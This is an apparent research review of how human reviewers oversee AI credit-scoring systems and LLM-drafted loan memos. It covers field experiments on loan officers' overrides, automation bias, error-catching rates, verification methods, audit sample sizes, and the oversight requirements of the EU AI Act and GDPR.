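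Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis without the defaulted loans and got similar results, although several of the soft-information effects were weaker. This doesn't fully answer Liu, because it removes the cases where the assumption distorts the results most. In another check, they assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount whatever their credit limit, up to the AI's limit. The benefits of soft information then shrank, and most were no longer significant at the 5% level. Hometown ties, remote areas and peer pressure still had harmful effects, so the evidence that officers can do harm is stronger than the evidence that they help.

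The data also include only approved loans, since Chinese privacy law prevents the lender from keeping information on rejected applicants. If an officer wrongly rejected someone whom the AI would have approved, the mistake doesn't appear in the data. The lender told the researchers that this rarely happens. Liu would like to see the number, and suggests that a share below 5% would be of little concern but 20% to 30% would call for much more caution. Officers may also approve doubtful applicants mainly when the interview goes well, which would make soft information look more useful than it is.

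### A slider for half the lenders

A randomized experiment can compare lenders who have more freedom with lenders who have less, so researchers don't need to construct a profit figure. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran one with 428 companies that offer trade credit, which means they sell goods to other businesses and let them pay later. A company called Credit2B gave these lenders a score and a recommended credit line for each customer, based on a neural network that predicted late payment. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

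Half the lenders, chosen at random, got a slider that let them raise or lower a customer's credit line to reflect their own expertise and private information. The others saw only the recommendation. The gap between what lenders lent and what the system recommended grew 18% more in the group with the slider. Total lending in that group did not grow, so lenders used the slider mainly to move credit between customers. Their increases were larger than their decreases, which suggests that they were looking for good customers the system had undervalued as well as for bad customers.

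On average, the customers of lenders with the slider later paid more promptly and had better credit scores. But the reduction in risk came entirely from very opaque private firms, those with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms on social media. Costello and colleagues conclude that the system could already get useful information from such alternative sources. The pallet maker's firm may be in the opaque group, though it would no longer be if she opened a social media account for it.

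Where several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse risks but also received more orders afterwards. A supplier that earns a good margin on its goods might reasonably accept some late payments to keep a customer, but a system trained only to predict late payment can't take that benefit into account. A bank has less reason to accept late payments, because most of its profit comes from the loan.

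### Another look at the same information

The slider helped where lenders probably knew something that the system didn't. Whether reviewers can add anything without such knowledge is less clear.

LendingClub, an American website for loans between individuals, set interest rates with an algorithm and then sent some borrowers for human verification. It chose some of these borrowers at random. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) uses LendingClub data from 2007 to 2020 to compare reviewed and unreviewed borrowers with identical credit profiles. The reviewed borrowers ended up with higher interest rates, and the size of the increase helped predict default beyond what the algorithm's rate could.

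High rates can also cause defaults by making loans harder to repay. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to test whether the higher rates had caused the defaults or reviewers had recognized existing risk, and found that it was mostly the latter. They think reviewers had the same information as the algorithm but interpreted it differently. They also allow that reviewers may have raised some rates out of caution, so an adjustment can predict default and still be too large. But a reviewer who saw a pay slip during verification, for example, would have had information the algorithm lacked.

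In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to judge simplified versions of real applications, and trained a credit-scoring model on the lender's repayment data. The specialists' judgment did not help predict repayment once the model's score was known, so the best strategy was to follow the score, which people find surprisingly hard to do.

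Some specialists got no help and others saw the full score. Three further groups saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. The group with the 50% threshold did best. It was 6 percentage points more accurate than the specialists without help and 4 points more accurate than those who saw the full score. It also decided about 7% faster than the group with the full score.

Less information can lead to better decisions if it keeps the specialist from counting the same concern twice. Suppose the score puts the borrower's chance of repaying at 60%, and the specialist dislikes something in the application. The score already takes that into account, so she should approve the loan. But 60% looks like a close call, and she may reject the loan because of her doubt. If she sees only "above 50%", the chance could be anywhere from 51% to 99%, so the message is more likely to outweigh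 her doubt.

The 50% threshold suited the experiment because specialists earned 10 cents for every correct decision, whether they approved or refused. In real lending, a bad approval usually costs more than a wrong rejection. If p is the chance of repayment, g the gain on a repaid loan and l the loss on a defaulted one, the lender should approve when pg > (1 − p)l, which means

p > l / (l + g).

If a bank gains €10 per €100 lent when a loan is repaid and loses €40 when it isn't, the threshold for approval is a 40 / 50 = 80% chance of repayment. A bank that used the experiment's 50% threshold would approve far too many loans.

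A plain yes or no also leaves out information that an informed reviewer needs. If the loan officer has just learned that the pallet maker's supermarket contract may fall through, it matters whether the score was barely or far above the threshold. Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory allows for reviewers with private information, but their experiment didn't test that case.

Men improved nearly four times as much as women with the system's help, although both did about equally well without it. Less experienced specialists also improved more than veterans. Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute these gaps to differences in willingness to rely on the system. Using a statistical model, they predict that choosing a threshold for each specialist from past decisions would raise accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points.

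### Showing the system's reasons

Another approach gives the reviewer more information instead of less. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2026), in *The Power of Disagreement*, tested this in a field experiment on loan applications. Evaluators first decided on their own, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. Some had limited information about the borrower and others had much more, and in each group only some saw the reasons for the recommendation.

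The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone, with more correct approvals and refusals. However, Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, reports that showing the reasons helped evaluators who had plenty of information but made things worse for those who had little. Those with little information may not have known enough about the borrower to tell a good reason from a bad one.

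In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said that showing evaluators the reasons for a recommendation made their overrides more selective, but not much more common. It reduced wrong rejections without significantly increasing bad approvals. Evaluators who too often disagreed with the system made worse decisions. The most useful warning sign was a recommendation that didn't fit its own reasons. For example, if a system recommended refusing the pallet maker but listed steady sales and punctual payments as its main factors, the officer would have a specific reason to look again.

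Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025) describes a companion experiment at an Asian microloan company. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) reports that evaluators saw either 12 ordinary facts about a borrower, such as income and payment history, or those plus 60 others, including online shopping and visits to cinemas and hospitals. Before the company introduced AI, 12.8% of its loans defaulted. With the larger set of facts, the default rate was 10.6% for evaluators alone, 5.2% for the algorithm alone and 3.1% for evaluators who also saw the algorithm's recommendation and reasons.

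The drop in the default rate from 5.2% to 3.1% may overstate the combination's benefit, because default rates alone can't show whether evaluators chose better borrowers or approved fewer of them. Lu and Zhang's explanation is still plausible. They suggest that the reasons prompted evaluators to connect facts they had overlooked, and that evaluators used some of those facts to correct the algorithm. It had relied heavily on online gaming, which was more common among men, and evaluators reduced the resulting gap between men and women when they reconsidered.

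However, reviewers don't always want to know the reasons for a prediction. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants played loan officers and used an AI's default predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. When an explanation revealed that the AI had penalized a borrower for being non-white or female, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximizing recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

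Chan interprets this as willful ignorance. In support of that reading, participants avoided explanations less when the explanations were described as purely financial, or when the borrower's demographic details were hidden. In another experiment, participants undervalued explanations that would have improved their accuracy when combined with what they already knew, so avoiding bad news wasn't the only cause. A bank that pays officers for repayment alone should probably show explanations by default instead of putting them behind a button.

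### Effort before and after the recommendation

Reviewers may put in less effort when they expect the system to do the work. In another trial on Lu's research page, buyers at a Chinese environmental technology company who saw an AI's purchasing recommendations put in less effort and relied on them too much, and costs rose. When only their managers saw the recommendations, the buyers worked harder, apparently because they felt supervised and in competition. Buying supplies differs from lending, but a bank could similarly show the score to the credit committee and let the officer write an assessment first.

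*The Incentive Effect of Scores* reports similar evidence from a randomized trial at a bank that used soft information in small-business lending. Committee members put in more effort when they merely expected a credit score to become available. They may have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of being less accurate than the score. Wang, Zhang and Lu's evaluators also had to commit to a judgment before they saw the recommendation, which may be part of why they did well.

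LLMs can reduce reviewers' effort even when the reviewers don't use them. Lu's page also summarizes a trial in which 59 professional evaluators judged 1,000 microloan applications, with the share of applicants who used an LLM ranging from none to 75%. When 15% to 30% of applicants used one, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers, and defaults did not rise. When 60% to 75% did, the applications were so alike that evaluators lost confidence in their ability to tell them apart. They put in less effort and grew more reluctant to approve, and the loans they made performed worse. Cong and colleagues' simulated lender, by contrast, could respond to polished applications by retraining.

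### Why the results differ

| Study | System | What the reviewer could add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Credit-scoring system with 20,000 variables | A 30-minute interview | Small average gain, but worse results on 43% of loans |
| Costello and colleagues | Neural network for trade credit | Knowledge of its own customers | Lower risk only among very opaque firms |
| Woo and colleagues | LendingClub's pricing algorithm | Another look at the borrower | Higher rates that helped to predict default |
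| Lu and Zhang | Machine-learning default predictions | Connections between up to 72 facts | Fewer defaults, given many facts and the system's reasons |
| Dreyfuss and Hoong | Credit-scoring model | Nothing, by design | Best results with a yes-or-no signal |

Private information explains much of the disagreement. Reviewers had it in the Chinese lender's interviews and in trade credit, and they helped most where the data were thin or needed explaining. Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists had none, so any departure from the score was probably a mistake. Private information less easily explains the LendingClub result, because reviewers there apparently had little of it and still recognized additional risk. Perhaps they could do so because LendingClub's algorithm was weaker than a current one. Reviewers who improved on a system from 2010 may add nothing once the lender buys a better one.

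The reviewers' aims differed too. A supplier might accept a risky customer for the sake of future orders. The Chinese officers had approval targets, and Chan's participants had a financial reason not to look. Better information about the borrower would not have been enough to fix the problem in any of these cases. Tying pay to loan quality helps with part of the problem, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest it can't make up for a crowded schedule.

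These differences also explain why one study favors hiding details and another favors showing them. A yes-or-no signal keeps a reviewer who has nothing to add from second-guessing the system, while reasons help a reviewer who knows enough to check them. A bank could therefore give officers a simple signal for small standard loans, and the full score with its reasons after a proper interview. It should also require an officer who overrides the system to state which fact the system lacked. She could write that the new buyer at the supermarket chain may cancel the contract, but not merely that she has a good feeling about the owner, even though that feeling may occasionally be right.

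An LLM can read the officer's notes and the transcript of the call, so the officer may no longer be the only one who knows about the new buyer. But the LLM may also have changed "more or less" to "secured", and then the officer's private information is what the owner actually said. The LLM's draft recommendation also comes with pages of argument, and the Boston Consulting Group experiment showed that such arguments can be convincing even when they are wrong.

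Field evidence on loan officers who work with such a system is only starting to arrive. Su (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a trial with 200 bank loan officers and 5,000 applications. Half the officers get one of two versions of an assistant, which the researchers build by training general AI models on the bank's past loans. The trial is due to end in September 2027. The researchers are recording the officer's assessment, the assistant's assessment and the final decision. For loans the bank makes, they should then be able to count how many of the assistant's errors the officers corrected and how many new errors the officers made.

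## Checking model-written text: what reviewers miss and which methods help

Su has not yet published results, so most of the evidence on how well people check a model's work comes from hospitals, central banks and researchers who code text. Reviewers in these settings, much like credit analysts, read fluent, mostly correct text, usually in a hurry, and have to find the errors.

### Automation bias

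Automation bias, or accepting a system's output without proper checking, leads to two kinds of error. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes them as errors of commission, where people accept something wrong, and errors of omission, where they overlook a problem that the system also missed. An analyst who copies "The supermarket contract is secured" into her recommendation makes an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if she never asks about the owner's other debts because the memo doesn't mention them.

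Wrong suggestions can strongly influence even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being given suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

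Those figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals that included this baseline, and wrong recommendations pushed their accuracy well below it. Neither experiment seems to have used an LLM, but *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians who used an LLM also showed automation bias when it was wrong. Fluent text may make the problem worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

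People also defer to a system more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The difficulty of checking is the factor a bank can most easily change. An analyst who has to search 200 pages for one covenant is more likely to trust the memo than one who can open the right page with one click.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about employees overlooking the mistakes of models that are usually right. Older research on inspectors and other monitors supports the concern. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that people become more likely to miss a signal as signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. An analyst who has found no errors in forty memos has little reason to expect one in the next.

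Multiplying Ali and colleagues' formula by the number of claims gives the number of errors that survive review. With N claims, a model error rate of e and a catch rate of d,

surviving errors = N × e × (1 − d).

Suppose a bank's analysts review 1,000 memos a year with 50 claims each, or 50,000 claims in total. At an error rate of 1.5%, 750 claims are wrong. If the analysts catch 60% of them, 300 remain. The bank then buys a better model that makes half as many errors, so the memos contain 375 wrong claims. If the analysts relax and catch only 20% of these, 300 still remain, but a bank that tracked only the model's accuracy would believe that its memos had improved.

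More volume makes this worse. If the new model is so cheap that the bank produces twice as many memos, 600 wrong claims survive. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a similar example, in which AI triples the number of applications an agency has to review. The agency makes mistakes half as often but still ends up with 50% more harmful approvals.

Paying reviewers for accuracy doesn't easily solve the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyze a reviewer who weighs her pay against the effort of checking. In a simple version, her catch rate d equals her effort, the effort costs her d²/2, and she earns R for every item that ends up correct. Extra effort raises her pay only when the model has made a mistake, so her best choice is

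d = R × e.

To keep her catching half the errors, the bank must set R at 10 when the model is wrong 5% of the time, and at 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule based only on accuracy, including random spot checks, the required pay grows without limit as the model makes fewer errors. Real analysts have other reasons to be careful, such as professional pride, but these may also weaken when analysts almost never find an error.

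The proposed remedy is to plant known errors. If a share ρ of the items contains a planted error, and the reviewer earns a bonus b for each one she corrects, she chooses to catch a share d = ρ × b of the errors, regardless of the model's own error rate. With planted errors in 5% of items and a bonus of 10, she catches half. The bank can make these errors by altering correct text or reusing mistakes that people caught earlier. They must look like real errors, and someone has to make sure none reaches the credit committee.

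Planted errors are useful even without a bonus because they measure the catch rate d, which the pilot bank in Ali and colleagues' study did not know. If analysts find 24 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is about 60%, plus or minus 15 percentage points.

The bank can't take this figure from another field, because catch rates vary widely. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only 1 of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. By contrast, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a draft that listed a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited the draft removed both errors, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

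### Two experiments at central banks

*Efficacy of AI RAG tools for complex information extraction and data annotation* (Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2025) tested how well analysts at the US Federal Reserve could extract facts from bank documents with a model's help. Three analysts answered up to 30 questions about each of nine large European banks, ranging from yes-or-no questions to requests for exact amounts. The study judged their answers against those another team had already produced through several rounds of review.

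A computer randomly chose about half of each bank's questions for analysts to answer by hand, using only the documents and a text search. For each of the rest, the analyst asked a retrieval-augmented tool one question and had to accept its first answer. At least two weeks later, the analysts returned to those questions and could ask the tool follow-up questions or open the documents.

| | By hand | Tool's first answer | Tool, free to follow up |
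|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 153 | 168 | 173 |
| Agreement with the vetted answers | 52.9% | 58.9% | 65.9% |
| Agreement on simple questions | 66.7% | 76.3% | 90.0% |
| Agreement on complex questions | 34.5% | 33.3% | 40.7% |
| Minutes per question | 4.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The tool's first answers were about as good as work by hand, as the 6 percentage point difference was not significant. When the analysts could follow up, they did significantly better than by hand and still needed less than a third of the time.

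The table also shows roughly how much the follow-up caught. The share of wrong answers fell from 41.1% to 34.1%, so the analysts removed a net of about one error in six. They opened the documents for only 39% of the complex questions, although about 59% of their final answers to those questions were wrong. They may often have been unable to tell which answers needed checking.

The study had only three analysts, and their results differed greatly. The one with the most AI experience went from 33.3% by hand to 75.0% with follow-up, while the one who knew the subject best went from 72.9% to 66.7%. In early results from two analysts, the tool's first answers were 17 points ahead of work by hand, but most of that lead disappeared when the third analyst's results were added. Seeing the questions a second time may also have helped the analysts in the last condition. The tool used Claude 3.5 Sonnet,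 from June 2024, with a simple search step. A current tool would probably give better first answers, leaving fewer errors to find, but the analysts might not find a larger share of them.

*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Some answered questions about an insurer's solvency report and others analyzed a large insurance dataset. In each group, the researchers randomly chose who could use a tool based on GPT-4o.

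When working with the report, people who had the tool scored 17% higher than those who didn't (2.21 versus 1.89 on a scale from 0 to 4) and took 33 minutes instead of 50. Longer answers may explain part of the higher score. On two of the questions, 35% and 25% of the answers written without the tool were little more than "yes" or "no", which earned few points. When working with the dataset, people who had the tool scored 12% lower and saved no time. Many of them were data specialists who had chosen that task, so they may have had little to gain.

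The tool helped most when the answer was in one section of the report, and its users did worse when they had to collect information from the whole document. Reviewing a loan file often requires collecting information in this way. To judge the pallet maker's supermarket contract, an analyst may need the call, the accounts and a letter from the customer.

### Quotations linked to the source

Putting a quotation beside each claim, with a link to the source passage, makes checking easier. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can check a linked quotation in seconds, much faster than a page of reasoning.

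Software can first check whether a quotation appears word for word in the source. This check would catch an invented quotation like the one in Deloitte's Australian report, if the software could search the text of the court judgment. The check may also reject some genuine quotations, as happened in Gun's study when a sentence ran across a page break.

A real quotation may still not support the claim. If the memo says "The supermarket contract is secured" beside the quotation "They've more or less said yes", an attentive analyst will see the problem. But the distributor's "Then we'd be gone by Christmas" seems to support the label "would leave" until the analyst reads the interviewer's question, which was about a 10% increase. The link should therefore show the quotation together with the question and a few lines on either side.

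Quotations can also reveal problems that a second run of the same model would not. Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer*, had GPT-5.2 look for three topics in 23 interviews about research data, count the mentions and quote each one. Two runs agreed perfectly on which interviews contained each topic. But the model counted 40 or 41 mentions of consent procedures, compared with 28 in the original researcher's codebook, and its counts for the other two topics were similarly high. A researcher can read the extra quotations and decide whether the model counted too much or the person missed something. Quotations don't help reviewers find passages that the model missed, because it quotes only the mentions it counts.

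### Checking each claim before a person reads

Software can also split a draft into claims, compare each one with the documents and mark it as supported, contradicted or unresolved. The analyst then starts with the contradicted claims. Luo and colleagues checked company memos this way, and reviewers agreed with 94% of the "refuted" labels, so starting with those claims would have been a good use of an analyst's time.

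The analyst saves less if she also reads every claim the software could not fully verify. Luo's program fully verified only 37% to 47% of claims, which leaves 27 to 32 to read in a 50-claim memo. If she reads only the contradicted ones, she depends on the "verified" label, which the program also gave to Home Depot's misplaced cash flow figure. This kind of check also can't find facts missing from the draft, because it starts from the claims the draft makes.

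How well a system chooses which outputs to send for human review can matter more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A bank that compares two memo tools by accuracy alone could choose the one that needs about a third more review.

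Automatic checkers can also be too strict. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models made 4,551 judgments of other models' compliance work. Detailed records of how the work was done led some of the checkers to confidently reject correct work, but did not make them miss errors. If most alarms are false, analysts will probably start to ignore them, including the ones that matter.

### Two coders and an adjudicator

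When two people code interviews independently and then resolve their differences, sometimes with a third person deciding, they catch slips and vague definitions because these problems tend to produce disagreement. They can still both misread a passage in the same way.

Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, ran into this problem when studying emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, a group of volunteer software projects, assessed new projects. Two experts independently labelled 120 emails and agreed on final labels. GPT-4o then labelled all 3,149 emails, and its mistakes showed that the experts' codebook hadn't made clear what to do when someone debates a criterion instead of applying it. A distributor's remark that "Everyone asks us whether we'd leave over the price" would be hard to label for the same reason, because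 it mentions leaving without threatening to leave. The researchers tightened the rule and corrected some of their original labels.

Two people who review the same memo can also miss the same errors. If each catches half the errors and their misses are unrelated, 25% of the errors remain (0.5 × 0.5). If both skip the same appendix, up to half may remain. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies this reasoning to doctors and models, and argues that a second reader improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. A bank might get more from its second reviewer by having them read the loan file and write down what matters instead of rereading the memo.

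### A second model as critic

GPT-4o's first-round labels were often wrong, so Dunivin and colleagues had it check them in a separate step. They gave it the email, the label's definition and the first round's reason for applying the label, and asked it to confirm or reject the label. The instructions described the two mistakes the researchers had seen most often: talking about a criterion without applying it, and ignoring the limits of a definition.

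The researchers compared the critic's verdicts with a person's for four of the six labels, using 60 emails per label. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they published.

| Label | Wrong labels among 60 | Wrong labels the critic rejected | Right labels it also rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the foundation's culture | 16 | 12 | 3 |
| Mentors' engagement | 32 | 27 | 7 |
| Compliance with policy | 12 | 7 | 0 |
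| Technical and market appeal | 28 | 21 | 2 |

The critic rejected 67 of the 88 wrong labels (76%) and 12 of the 152 right ones (8%). Agreement with human coders on mentors' engagement rose from a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.78. This is a good result for a model checking itself, and the specific instructions probably explain much of it. But the researchers wrote those instructions after studying the same errors, so the critic might do worse on new ones.

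The critic received only emails that already had the label, so it could not find any that the first round had missed. Dunivin and colleagues suggest telling the first model to label generously and having the critic remove the labels that don't fit. That would suit the consultancy, which would rather read a few harmless remarks than overlook a large customer's threat. Dunivin and colleagues also recommend checking a sample of the passages without labels when a label is common.

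Critics can also help when a model invents the codes. In Lin, Cheng and colleagues' *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (2026), critics with different points of view revised codes for interviews about software teams. With GPT-5, this raised the share of the model's codes that matched a human one from 23.6% to as much as 46.9%. When the model revised its work without a particular point of view, the share rose to 32.3%. With a critic told to stay close to the speakers' own words, the model recovered 88.2% of the human codes, up from 70.6%.

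However, the revised codes were less varied, with diversity falling from 25.9% to between 11% and 18% on the researchers' measure. Merging similar codes makes a list easier to read, but it could also fold the remark about the full warehouse into "rising orders". Codes counted as matching the human ones if software rated them as similar in meaning, so a broad code could match a more precise one.

### Debate about a credit case

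In a debate, several copies of a model argue opposing positions. *Structured Debate Improves Corporate Credit Reasoning in Financial AI* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three South Korean companies, using information such as news, patents and changes of management. For each company, three copies of GPT-4o argued that it would be able to repay its loans, and three argued that this was doubtful. They went through ten steps of claims, cross-examination, rebuttals and closing statements. Another copy then combined the arguments into a report that kept both sides without naming a winner.

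Five credit professionals compared these debate reports with simpler ones, in which one copy of the model listed the points for and against, without knowing which system had written which report. On a scale from 1 to 5, the debate reports had a median rating of 4 and the simpler ones 3, both for how well they supported their assessments and for practical use. Ratings for trustworthiness did not differ significantly. A debate report took 92 seconds to produce and a simpler one took 12, while professionals said they spent about 32 minutes on a case.

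The professionals rated how convincing they found the reports, but nobody checked whether the reports were right. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, consultants found GPT-4's reasons convincing even when its recommendation was wrong. The 32 minutes also cover a person's whole analysis, while the 92 seconds don't include the time someone needs to check the report.

Debate should work best against a one-sided memo. In the pallet maker's case, the doubting side might ask whether anyone has signed the supermarket contract, which gives the analyst a useful question for the owner. But if the debaters see only the summary, which calls the contract "secured", they may argue about how much it is worth without doubting that it exists.

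### Correcting speakers during the meeting

The people on a call know who said what, so they can correct some errors before anyone writes a memo. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows participants a short running summary. Someone who sees a mistake can say, for example, that Rosa, not Sara, mentioned a risk. The model finds the passage, changes the name and keeps the recording as a new sample of Rosa's voice.

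On 16 recorded meetings, this reduced the share of speech credited to the wrong person from 22.05% to 10.43%. Better splitting of the audio where one speaker followed another alone brought the error down to 17.33%. Changing the names in the corrected passages did not reduce it further. The rest of the gain came from the new voice samples, which helped the system recognize the same people later.

GPT-4o simulated the participants in this test and had access to the true transcript. In an earlier check, about a fifth of its corrections were wrong. It made one correction every 104.5 seconds on average, or about 23 in a 40-minute call, which few business owners would tolerate. In a small pilot, three of the researchers made 13 corrections in 51 minutes of conversation. The prototype detected nine of them, and the corrections took up nearly 8% of that time.

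The system corrects names but not meanings. It could show that the finance manager, not the owner, wanted to wait before ordering the machine, but it would leave the word "secured" unchanged. The loan officer could read the main points back at the end of the call, giving the owner a chance to say that the contract still depends on the new buyer.

### Reading the source first

Most of these methods start from the draft, so they give reviewers nothing to check when a fact is missing. Reviewers tend to correct what they can see. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, doctors often revise details such as names, doses and test results. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it warns that omissions may be particularly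 hard to spot.

A reviewer who reads the source first can form her own view of what matters. If the analyst reads the transcript of the pallet maker's call and writes down "new buyer could change the contract", she will notice when the memo doesn't mention the buyer. If she reads the memo first, she may accept the word "secured" and see no particular reason to open the transcript.

The study of emergency department notes gives some indirect evidence about what reviewers miss. An audit of 50 model-written drafts found six omissions. Six physicians had also written notes on those cases by hand, working from the source, and 15 of their 36 notes included the item the model had left out. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing items were not very important. But the physicians were writing their own notes, so the study doesn't show what they would have noticed when reviewing the model's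 drafts.

Experiments on the order of work have had mixed results. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically when they must decide before seeing its recommendation, and Wang, Zhang and Lu's loan evaluators did well under such a rule. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which cognitive forcing, techniques meant to make people stop and reconsider, did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. These findings are about decisions, not about whether reviewers notice missing sentences.

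Researchers could test whether reading order matters by giving half the reviewers the transcript first and the other half the draft memo first, then counting the omissions each group finds. They don't appear to have tried this with loan files. Until they do, reading the transcript first is a reasonable precaution for large or doubtful loans, but a 40-minute call produces perhaps 6,000 words, which take about 25 minutes to read. For smaller loans, the analyst could list the few facts on which repayment depends and search the transcript for them before opening the memo.

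### How many claims to audit

A bank can also check a random sample of claims against the source after its analysts have finished. To find out how many it needs, it can use the formula for at least one error and solve for the number of claims n. With an error rate e and a 95% chance of meeting an error,

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e).

At an error rate of 1.5%, this gives 198.2, so the bank needs 199 claims. If the auditors check 199 claims thoroughly and find nothing wrong, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.5%. For small error rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives almost the same answer (3 / 0.015 = 200).

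Auditors miss errors too. If they notice only 60% of errors, the share of claims in which they find one drops to 0.9%, and the bank needs to audit 332 claims for the same 95% chance of finding at least one error.

The 200 claims should come from many memos, because errors cluster. About 60% of the memos in Luo's study contained no refuted claims. If reviewers instead checked four whole memos of 50 claims each, all four would have no refuted claims about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), so the chance that the sample would contain an error would be 87% instead of 95%.

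A sample of this size shows whether errors exist but gives only a rough estimate of how common they are. Three errors in 199 claims would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 4.3%. To estimate a rate of 1.5% to within half a percentage point, the bank would need around 2,270 claims. The same human checks can also help correct statistics based on the model's labels, as in the comparison of farmers and shopkeepers.

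Auditors should also read some complete files to find omissions, and they should record how serious each error is. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians examined 356 of 7,545 notes for wrongly included material, omissions, inventions and bias. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. A bank could use a similar scale, on which a wrong floor area might score 0 and a missing covenant 5. A random sample isn't enough for the few figures that decide whether a loan passes, such as available cash and existing debts, so an analyst should check those in every memo.

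## What law and bank supervisors require of human review

Legal requirements in the European Union and the United States mostly concern refused applicants, who may be entitled to a person's judgment, the true reasons for the refusal, or both, depending on the country. The law doesn't specify how many claims a bank must audit. Strategy work has no close equivalent to these requirements, because a consultancy's duties to its client come mainly from their contract.

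### Credit under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts stricter duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Annex III, which lists these uses, includes systems intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except for systems that detect fraud. Lawmakers included credit assessment systems because they help determine whether people can get money, housing or a phone contract, and may repeat old patterns of discrimination.

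Natural persons are human beings, not companies. If the pallet maker borrows as a sole trader, the entry probably covers a system that assesses her. If her limited company borrows, the entry probably doesn't apply unless the bank also uses the system to assess her as a guarantor.

Article 6 exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks from being classed as high-risk, and a bank might argue that this covers a model that only summarizes calls. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation. It could therefore cover a tool that transcribes the call, but is much less likely to cover one that describes the owner's ability to repay.

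Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system

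Article 26 also requires the bank that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum review time per file. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match for some biometric identification, but it has no such rule for credit.

The duty on automation bias is probably the easiest to meet formally. A provider could put a warning on the screen and a bank could run a short course, but the consultants Boston Consulting Group trained and warned did no better than those without training. Some banks in the ECB's workshops counted only explaining a decision to customers who ask as having a human in the loop. This would clearly fall short, because nobody could override the decision beforehand.

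Banks don't have to comply with any of this yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new date covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain both Article 14 and Article 26. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempted most high-risk systems already in use on the start date until their design changed significantly. Such an exemption gives banks a reason to install a system early and avoid significant changes to its design.

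### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies three conditions in Article 22: a decision about an individual, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so an applicant doesn't have to invoke it.

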